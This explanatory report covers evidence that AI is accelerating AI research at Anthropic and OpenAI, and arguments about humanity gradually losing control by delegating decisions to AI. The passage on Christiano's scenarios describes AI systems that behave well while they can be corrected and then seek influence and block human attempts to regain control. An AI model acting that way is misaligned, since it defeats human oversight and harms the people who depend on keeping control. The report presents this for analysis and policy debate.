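Anthropic's models began to improve faster about a year after OpenAI's did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most detailed investigation, estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress had about doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

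One of METR's main measures was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, EconoTimes reports, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave results from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It also thought causes unrelated to AI had probably contributed to the gains in late 2025.

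The 80% figure is a judgement that outsiders can't check. METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Anthropic redacted evidence that it said could help other developers, and even the people at METR who saw this evidence found several plausible interpretations for much of it.

Anthropic's figures get smaller as they get closer to measuring actual results. Its engineers ship about eight times as much code, they think they are about four times as productive, and its models are improving about twice as fast. The figures cover different periods, but this pattern would be expected if research needs more than code. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat, some estimates reached 12 times, according to EconoTimes. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered without much thought.

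The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests an explanation in which AI contributes very little to the acceleration. The rate at which models improve has roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. Perhaps both accelerations came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, Anthropic's progress should now continue at a steady rate, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should make it accelerate again.

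The size of the speed-up also depends heavily on one model. In Epoch AI's public data, Anthropic's best score rose about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times the earlier rate. If the series ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5, the later rate is about 16 points a year, or 1.3 times the earlier rate.

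dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with this in mind. A single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, fits the data well if growth afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had argued that a jump alone couldn't explain the data, and dprkay's version agrees with that, since it needs the faster growth too.

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, though the rate of improvement may have risen by much less than a factor of two. Even a doubling could come from a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself, which is how Naam judges the current one. The index also covers work with checkable answers, and models have done much worse on open-ended jobs, such as those in Epoch AI's tests.

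### The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic evidence of acceleration comes from OpenAI. In November 2026 it published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, partly to propose shared limits on how fast companies advance. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Averaging over a text of *n* tokens gives

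*loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. OpenAI calls this average the log-perplexity and measured it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models assign to the correct token rose about 2% a year before the break and has risen about 17% a year since.

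Researchers would normally expect the opposite. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

The factor of seven is large partly because the earlier line was so flat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If it had fallen by 0.05 a year instead, the same results for 2026 would show only a threefold acceleration. The factor also depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of four to ten, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

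AI-driven research is one possible cause of the break. The timing fits, because AI agents were then taking over much of the coding at AI companies, and OpenAI's use of research compute for AI coding work grew 100-fold in about half a year.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes are enough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so it had a stock of human ideas that it hadn't yet used in a large model, and more chips than its earlier training runs had needed. Then came a model code-named Spud, in about March 2026, which OpenAI's president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. About five or six months separate Spud from the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, by gw's estimate. The largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time to scale up again.

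By a rough calculation, such a backlog could be large enough. Three years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a total fall of about 0.18, which averages about 0.05 a year over the whole period. OpenAI's researchers could have been making steady progress all along, with most of it reaching finished models only in 2026. The calculation can't show that this happened, but it means the steep line alone is weak evidence for a self-improvement loop.

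The break might also come partly from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects this, but doubts it himself. He also mentions that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer fits more text into each token, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the figures don't correct for the change, they could understate the progress made in 2024. The change came too early to have caused the drop in 2026, but it could have made the line before the drop look too flat.

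Better training data is another candidate. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of publicly known methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute used to train leading models, so the balance may be different at full scale. But if data matters this much, OpenAI could have lowered its loss on code considerably by finding or generating better code to train on. That would improve this measurement more than the model's performance on other tasks.

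Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. That supports gw's account of a backlog at OpenAI, because a company whose pretraining never stalled would have less catching up to do. The smaller acceleration that the two companies may share needs another explanation, such as AI's help with research or the arrival of better chips at both companies. The two curves are based on different texts, so we can't compare their slopes directly.

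### Why capability scores show no similar break

If OpenAI's models suddenly got much better at predicting text, their test scores should rise faster too. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break in its trend in early 2026.

Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, in a note that Techkoll describes. A model can do well on a test because it learned a lot in pretraining, or because it makes good use of the text it generates while working on the problem. Capability tests let models generate plenty of text, so either strength can raise a score. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews notes of this kind less thoroughly than its reports.

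Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses the same limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

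Something must have offset the sudden gain from pretraining, though, for the scores to rise steadily through 2026. Perhaps the gains from reinforcement learning slowed just as those from pretraining sped up. In that case OpenAI's progress came from a different source but was no faster overall, and the break in the loss curve would be much less alarming than it looks. The indices may also miss what the newer models do best, since it was easier to write tests for older models. The famous mathematical problems that AI solved in the autumn are some reason to take this possibility seriously.

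### What further data could settle

Each explanation of OpenAI's break leads to different predictions:

| Explanation | Loss at a fixed amount of training compute | Loss of the next few models |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research | Keeps falling faster than before 2026 | Continues to fall quickly, perhaps more quickly |
| Delayed human research | Drops once as the old ideas go in | Returns to a slower decline |
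| Compute catch-up | Shows no unusual drop | Slows once training runs use the available chips |
| Measurement error | Depends on the text and tokenizer | Shows no break on other texts |

OpenAI could test the third explanation right away by publishing how much compute each of the 13 models used. A dated list of the main improvements, noting whether a person or an AI had each idea, would help distinguish the first two. Ideas from 2024 used in a 2026 model would count in favour of gw.

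METR's hypothesis is also easy to test. Researchers could give old and new models the same tests and strictly limit how much text each may generate. If the hypothesis is right, scores under a tight limit should follow pretraining loss more closely and rise sharply for 2026 models.

None of this would measure the strength of the loop. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers, because estimates of the returns to research effort depend on that division. A randomised trial inside a company would be even better. Researchers may refuse to work without AI, as METR's programmers did, but a company could randomly assign this year's model to some projects and last year's to others. If projects with the newer model finished much sooner, and that difference grew with each new model, the loop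 would be getting stronger.

Outsiders would need enough access to check the results. Anthropic says it plans to place independent evaluators inside the company and let them monitor figures such as the share of research that AI does. How useful the evaluators are will depend on what they are allowed to publish, since METR's reviewers also had good access but had to leave out most of their best evidence.

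## How control could be lost by delegation

Gradual loss of control doesn't depend on AI improving itself, or even on AI progress speeding up. The argument that Kulveit and colleagues make for it comes down to five premises:

- Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and pass on ideas.
- AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
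- Competition punishes anyone who keeps people in place anyway.
- As people lose influence in one area, they also lose the means to defend it in the others.
- The loss becomes permanent before anyone stops it.

The first premise, that institutions stay in line partly because they need human work and thought, is the least familiar. Most people would credit elections, legal rights and consumer choice. Kulveit and colleagues agree that these matter, but think people overlook the need for human work and thought because no society has ever done without them.

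### Why institutions need people

People influence the economy as workers and as customers. Companies have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, and they make the things that people want to spend those wages on. Suppose households do 70% of all spending, and wages pay for 50 of those 70 percentage points. If AI replaced most workers, total wages fell by four-fifths, and other buyers made up the difference, households would do only 30% of the spending. Producers would then have much less reason to care what households want.

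If total output kept growing, this would be relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

A government needs taxes, officials to carry out its policies, and soldiers and police to enforce them. People provide all of these, and they can refuse. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on protesters and joined them. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its ministries on AI and policed the streets with machines would face much less risk of refusal. Oil-rich states are a rough parallel, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Many political scientists think this makes them less democratic, though they disagree about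 how strong the effect is.

Culture also depends on people, who invent ideas, repeat them and choose among them. An idea that ruins everyone who adopts it tends to die out with its followers. But AI can now produce and spread cultural material by itself. A media company might use it to find whatever keeps each viewer watching, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in its profile of the problem that such entertainment could develop into political persuasion. This is the vaguest of the three mechanisms, because culture has no equivalent of a wage or a tax receipt to measure, and people have complained about every new medium. It still matters because it could change what people want, and they might then not object to losing influence elsewhere.

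Normally these parts of society restrain one another. Voters can make a government regulate a company, and journalists can expose them both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks could weaken together, because AI would replace people in all three areas at once. A government that gets most of its revenue from a few AI-run industries will hesitate to restrict them. Those industries can also pay for political campaigns and own the media that report on them.

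### One lender, step by step

An imaginary lender has 20 loan officers and receives 10,000 applications a year. At first, an officer reads each application, forms a view and then looks at an AI's estimate of the risk. If the AI rates an applicant as riskier because their income fell, but the officer learns that the cause was an illness that is now over, the officer can still grant the loan. The officers still make the decisions, and the AI helps them decide a little better.

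The estimates prove accurate, so the lender has the AI rank all the applications and asks officers to approve the ranking. The lender keeps five officers, who each have under an hour for a case that used to take most of a morning. They may overrule the AI, but they have to explain why, and their managers blame them if the loan goes bad, whereas nobody blames them for agreeing with the ranking. The officers still have formal authority over every loan, but the managers who choose the AI's target and the cut-off score now have more influence over who gets credit. The European Union's Court of Justice similarly ruled in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

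Next, the AI approves and refuses applications by itself, and two auditors check 200 of its decisions a year. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1% of applicants, or 100 people. A random sample of 200 decisions will contain about two of these mistakes on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13).

The auditors also have to recognise wrong refusals. A bad loan eventually shows up as a default, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender's records contain no sign of the mistake. Auditors can correct the few errors they find, and managers can still change the AI's instructions, provided someone notices a problem.

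Ten years later, the original officers have left. Their successors have never judged an application without AI, and when they audit a decision, they ask a second AI to explain it. The board can still switch the system off, but nobody at the company could process the next morning's applications. Directors who dislike the results can change supplier, but they can't go back to their own staff's judgement. A regulator could order changes, but it would need people who can recognise a bad lending decision, and it used to hire them from lenders.

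The lender moves from each stage to the next to cut costs. Suppose a decision by an officer costs $150 and one by the AI costs $10. On a one-year loan of $10,000, the difference equals 1.4 percentage points of interest. A lender that keeps its officers has to charge more or earn less, and the AI may also be better at picking borrowers. The lender goes through all the stages without anyone deciding that people should stop controlling credit.

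*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity losing control through a build-up of such local and often rational delegations, since humanity has no central authority that could lose control all at once. It also attributes much of humanity's resilience to having many parts that fail in different ways. A hundred lenders with their own loan officers make different mistakes, so an applicant wrongly refused by one can try another. If the lenders all use the same AI, they will probably all refuse the same person.

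### Christiano's and Kasirzadeh's versions

Christiano described much of this process in the first of the two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants someone to vote for a candidate can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help that person work out whether the candidate would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether it has succeeded.

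AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects measurable goals to crowd out the ones that people care about. Police forces would reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, and companies would raise profits by manipulating customers. People could choose better measures for a while, but eventually the system would become too complicated to repair without AI, and they would have to judge the AI's repairs by yet another measure. Christiano thinks there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

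Christiano sees the underlying failure as technical, because developers haven't found a way to make AI try to do what people really want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers solved that problem. The lender's AI might do exactly what the lender asks, but applicants would still have no influence over a company that no longer needs people to run it.

In Christiano's second, more violent scenario, some AI systems learn to seek influence. They behave well while people can still correct them, and stop behaving well when a crisis leaves people too weak to recover. He thinks the first scenario could rapidly turn into the second. He also expects a faster takeoff to make failure look more like the familiar story of a sudden takeover, because AI would have less time to spread through society first.

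*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" catastrophes, caused by a single overwhelming event, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up until a further shock causes a permanent collapse. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes Kasirzadeh's main scenario as a combination of manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

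AI ethics researchers already study these harms. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said that his worries about human survival differ from the concerns of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Kasirzadeh replies that one kind of harm could lead to the other.

A rise in AI-related fraud, cyberattacks and financial crises would be evidence for her account, but in that of Kulveit and colleagues, services might work better than ever while people lost control.

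### Votes, rights and property

People who no longer work would still have votes, legal rights and property. This is a strong objection to the premise that institutions serve people because they need their work. Pensioners in rich countries do little paid work, yet governments treat many of them generously because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one afterwards, so a government can grow rich from something other than its citizens' work without turning against them.

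Kulveit and colleagues reply that formal powers work only as long as institutions act on them. Someone has to count the votes, carry out court rulings and pay the dividend. Today those people are human, and many have a personal stake in the outcome, such as parents who live on a pension. Norway tests only part of the premise, because its oil money didn't remove its need for human judges, police officers and civil servants.

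Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argued that owning capital won't prevent disempowerment. *What failure looks like* gives one reason, which is that AI advisers could manipulate investors into believing they had used their companies' growing profits to change the world when they hadn't. Even with honest advisers, the imaginary lender's shareholders would lose money if they voted to bring back the loan officers, though they could do so at any time.

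The objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment. People who start out with votes can use them to secure an income from AI's profits, and only a considerable breakdown of democracy would stop them. But an income doesn't give them much say over what AI-run companies and ministries do. Most people also own too little capital to influence a large company, so they would depend mainly on their votes.

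### Slow adoption and human control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will replace people so easily. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* and its follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which had profound effects but took a long time to produce them. Developers have to build a model and turn it into a product. People then have to learn to use the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. That last step can be very slow. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

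Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does good or harm only when someone puts it to use, so people have many opportunities to intervene. They also think that keeping AI under control doesn't require working out how to give it the right goals, and doesn't look particularly hard. They predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, the manipulative advisers Christiano describes are much less of a threat.

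The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that adoption will be slow and that controlling AI is enough even when it lacks the right goals. But gradual disempowerment doesn't require fast adoption. The imaginary lender took more than ten years to lose its skills, and the result would have been the same if it had taken thirty. Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time to decide which powers they want to keep.

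Adoption can also speed up without users deciding anything, when a company changes a default. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's reasoning models nearly a year after the first ones came out. Then ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically, and use of the reasoning models rose dramatically. The same could happen at a lender if its software supplier made "approve the AI's ranking" the default setting.

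Their confidence about control mostly concerns AI that might break its limits, but the lender's AI never breaks them. They also call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and they don't try to predict what happens after the period they describe. Someone could therefore accept nearly everything they write about the next few decades and still worry that people will intervene less and less often when they have the chance.

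### One law for every competitor

A law could remove much of the pressure to delegate. If every lender had to let a trained officer decide each refusal, none would lose business by employing officers. This is the best answer to the premise about competition, and governments have often imposed common rules on whole industries. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which *Why do we need social singularity?* mentions, settled a fight between railway companies by setting a standard track width for new lines. The Great Western Railway kept some of its wider track until 1892, so changing existing lines took much longer than passing the law.

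The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US Congress list certain high-risk uses of AI, and that the executive branch need congressional approval before deploying AI for any of them. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor are wary of extraordinary powers but still think better policymaking is important and hard.

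If a law requires only that a person approve each loan, an officer can comply by clicking through 2,000 AI rankings a year. A better rule would require lenders to show that their officers can still judge cases without AI, perhaps by testing them on old applications.

National laws also cannot bind foreign rivals, which matters much more for armies than for consumer credit. A country can refuse a licence to any lender that breaks its rules, but it cannot legally prevent a rival from automating its army, and Christiano expects countries that slow down to fall behind economically and militarily. So law could probably protect human control over credit, schools or hospitals for a long time, while governments still felt pressure to automate their defences.

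It also matters when these laws are passed, because Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken the institutions that would have to pass and enforce them. A parliament can regulate lenders fairly easily while it has independent experts and a tax base that doesn't depend on AI. If it waits until it relies on AI companies for expertise and tax revenue, it may no longer be able to.

### Advisers that warn their users

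80,000 Hours also lists the objection that advanced AI would help people deal with the problem. If everyone had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them before they handed over too much control.

A warning might not be enough. The lender's adviser could tell its directors that the whole industry was about to lose the ability to check its own decisions, and that the lender would go out of business if it alone kept its officers. If both statements were true, the directors would still have good reason to let the officers go. Advisers could help by organising lenders to ask for a common rule. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests while staying competitive with other AI systems.

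Relying on the adviser can itself reduce a person's independence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models someone who consults an AI that can only give advice. In simplified notation, it measures disempowerment as

*D = V_alone − V_now*

*V_alone* is what the person could have achieved at the start without the AI, and *V_now* is what they can expect to achieve if they carry on as they are. The model measures both against the person's original goals. A helpful adviser raises *V_now*, so *D* can fall below zero, meaning the person is better off than they would have been without the AI.

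The model also includes what the person could still achieve if they ignored the advice. Under its assumptions, this declines as the adviser's influence grows, even if the person's goals never change. Suppose someone could achieve 60 alone at the start and achieves 80 with the adviser, so *D* is −20 and the arrangement looks like a success. After years of reliance, they might achieve only 30 alone. If the adviser then became less reliable, the person would have much less to fall back on than when they started.

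This is a mathematical result about an imaginary person, so we can't use it to estimate how quickly real people lose their independence. But it does show that we can't judge the danger by whether users are better off. The lender could have higher profits and fewer defaults every year until it needed someone to make a decision without AI and found that no one could.

### Resistance and reversal

Every development in the five premises pushes towards loss of control. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, considers this the main flaw in the gradual accounts. His paper *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out feedback that would reduce the danger. People who lose their jobs or their independence to AI can strike, sue, vote or riot, and companies and governments may change course because they fear this.

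Jedlička stresses that people act on what they believe is happening. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly think it is failing and all withdraw their money. Likewise, if the public blames AI for a wave of layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them. Fear of a future AI could therefore change how companies develop and use AI long before that system exists. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". If a prediction of disempowerment convinces people, they could even prevent it from coming true.

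He also gives reasons to expect strong resistance. AI threatens the jobs of highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than workers in earlier waves of automation. A worldwide loss of control would also have to happen under different political systems. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's Communist Party keeps a tight grip on the economy.

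But some people would fight on AI's side. Many would earn their living from AI companies, and others might become attached to AI companions. Jedlička imagines these "AI-loyalists" in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or their independence. He thinks AI could bring social conflict, perhaps violent, with results nobody can predict, and he doesn't expect people to notice the problem and calmly fix it.

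Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but Jedlička objects that they treat it only briefly and assume AI-equipped security forces would contain it. That assumption is reasonable for a state that has already automated its police and army, but it doesn't explain why people would stay quiet earlier, while soldiers and police were still human and might sympathise with them.

Past resistance to new technology has had mixed results. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent troops, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines spread anyway. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The government suppressed these riots too, but many farmers were slow to bring the machines back. For that reason the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé,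 whose book Jedlička cites, judged the riots far more successful than the Luddites.

Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. They had leverage because the studios couldn't yet make films and programmes without them.

Opponents of nuclear power have won without that kind of leverage. In 1978 Austrians voted, by a margin of less than one percentage point, against opening a completed nuclear power station, and it never operated. Germany got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last reactors in 2023. A country can therefore give up a technology it has come to rely on, though Germany took more than twenty years to do it.

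These cases support Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but they give less reason to think that resistance would succeed. The writers had work that the studios needed. Austrians and Germans had votes, and their countries had other sources of electricity. Delegation to AI could take away people's bargaining power and their alternatives, because it makes their work less necessary and erodes the skills they would need to do without AI. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, when the harm is still hard to see.

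Jedlička accepts part of this. He notes that some dangers become visible only after a technology is firmly established, as happened with fossil fuels and climate change. A failed revolt could also strengthen the existing order for decades. He even thinks gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. His critique makes a smooth, unopposed decline much less plausible, but we can't say how much it reduces the danger, because neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues give odds.

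### When the loss becomes permanent

People have often lost influence over their societies and later regained it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country might have AI-run ministries in 2050 and still be able to replace them.

In an interview with AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to go back. They would have nothing to replace AI with, and the AI systems could stop them from trying. *What failure looks like* gives an example of the second problem, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. The second problem requires AI systems with aims of their own, which the five premises don't assume, but the first can arise even if AI remains perfectly obedient.

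*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how governments might lose control by delegating work to AI. In this scenario, governments spend their money and staff time on visible crises, so experts on long-term problems leave. AI takes over more of the work, and the remaining people get less practice. Once human skill falls below some level, no institution is willing to pay to rebuild it. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI recommends.

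In Sahoo's simulations, governments reach that level within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as procedures for challenging AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures are not a forecast, because they come from Sahoo's equations and the values he chose for them, with no data from real governments. The conclusion that safeguards only delay the loss of control also depends on those equations and values.

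Lost skills alone probably could not make the loss of control permanent. Suppose a country had only 50 people left who could judge a loan application without AI, and each of them could train one more person every two years. If their trainees did the same, there would be 3,200 after 12 years. Even if nobody had the skill, people could relearn it from old records and their own mistakes. The country would recover, though slowly and at great expense.

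The danger is that something could stop people during those 12 years. A rival country that kept using AI might overtake them, or a government that no longer needed its citizens might refuse to let them try. People might also no longer want to try. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* warns that humanity could lose the ability to set its goals as well as the ability to achieve them.

Some people might not regard losing control this way as a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours mentions a future in which benevolent AI runs society and people are happy, and another in which humanity willingly leaves the future to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats which kinds of influence matter as partly a moral question. Still, people may be wrong about how benevolent the AI is, so handing over control is much safer if they can later reverse the choice.

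Keeping that option open might not cost much if people start early. Sahoo proposes reserving some important decisions for human deliberation and accepting the inefficiency. Suppose the imaginary lender had done this with 5% of its applications, or 500 a year, which is enough work for one officer. At an extra $140 each, these decisions would have raised its average cost per application by $7, or 0.07 percentage points of interest on a $10,000 loan. The lender would still have had someone who could judge an application unaided. It could also have found out how often the AI was wrong by lending to some people whom the AI would have refused.

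## How far decisions have already been handed over

The imaginary lender took more than ten years to reach the point where nobody on its staff could judge a loan without AI. Real companies and governments could be anywhere along that path. Figures for "AI adoption" don't show where, because they mix up four different situations:

| Level | What it means | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | AI does part of the work, and a person still forms their own view | Ask people, or count what they do |
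| Reliance | The work would suffer if the AI disappeared | Take the AI away |
| Deference | A person accepts the AI's answer without forming their own view | Change the AI's answer and see whether the decision changes |
| No way back | People can't take the decision back even if they want to | Try to reverse it |

People start handing decisions to AI when they accept its answers without checking them. Relying on a tool isn't enough, since an accountant would struggle without a spreadsheet but still decides what to calculate. People who defer to AI can also start checking its answers again, so they lose control only when they can no longer do that.

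### What companies have handed over

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports that about 20% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 9% in 2023. These figures measure only use, so a firm that translates its emails with AI counts the same as one that lets AI set its prices. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in major corporate decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). That would be much closer to a measure of delegation, but adoption surveys rarely cover it.

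*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) covers more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. Where these companies introduced AI, workers did less of the work themselves and spent more time supervising. For example, doctors checked notes that AI had written from recordings of appointments. One technology company used a language model to sort customers' questions but a simpler program to send fixed replies, because the company couldn't predict what the model would write.

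So these companies used AI, and some probably relied on it, but people generally still made the final decisions. Armstrong and Shah began to hear about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves, only near the end of their research. They considered agents a small step beyond older office automation. They also note that large, established companies change slowly and that new competitors might organise work very differently.

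Software developers have handed over much more. Programming accounts for nearly half of what agents do through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic finds that even in programming, people decide what to build and the agent decides how. At Anthropic, AI completes about a quarter of R&D work with only high-level supervision. Most other professions are far behind. In Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 researchers, 81% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents.

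Some companies have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in August, 56% of firms using autonomous agents let them make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered the survey, and the figures combine firms that already do this with those that only plan to. Still, companies can hand over less when they doubt an agent's reliability, which fits Jedlička's point that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out resistance.

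There is less evidence about reliance, because companies seldom take AI away to see what happens. One example comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found a growth that could become cancerous fell from 28% to 22%. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of the same effect in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that long use of automation weakens the skills people need to supervise it.

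### Whether AI is replacing people

If institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, large job losses would be an early sign of gradual disempowerment. Such losses haven't happened so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000, according to *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026).

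Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in December 2026 (*Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, or about 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in an ordinary month. The true share could be lower, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or higher, because they may avoid mentioning it.

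Layoff figures also leave out people whom companies never hire. Armstrong and Shah found slower hiring of junior software workers, though they couldn't tell whether AI had already reduced the need for them or employers merely expected it to. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do the work, and employment held up better where AI mostly assists.

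AI therefore seems to be assisting most workers and replacing some beginners. Although the numbers are small, this could still matter for control, because those beginners would otherwise have gained the experience to check AI's work later. The imaginary lender lost its skills in the same way.

AI could still replace more workers. ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) describes a forecast that AI could succeed at most of the work tasks in the study 80% to 95% of the time by 2029. But success here means work of "minimally sufficient" quality, which many employers wouldn't accept.

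### Experts who let the agent choose

People can keep their jobs and still stop making the decisions. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professional analysts who worked with an AI coding agent. The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advice service for farms. They also made four technical choices, such as how to measure productivity, in which either option was reasonable.

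A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

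This is strong evidence of deference, though the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Accepting a suggestion can be sensible when both options are reasonable, but the four choices apparently affected the outcome. The agent's random preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. When the agent argued directly for a recommendation, the effect was only 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

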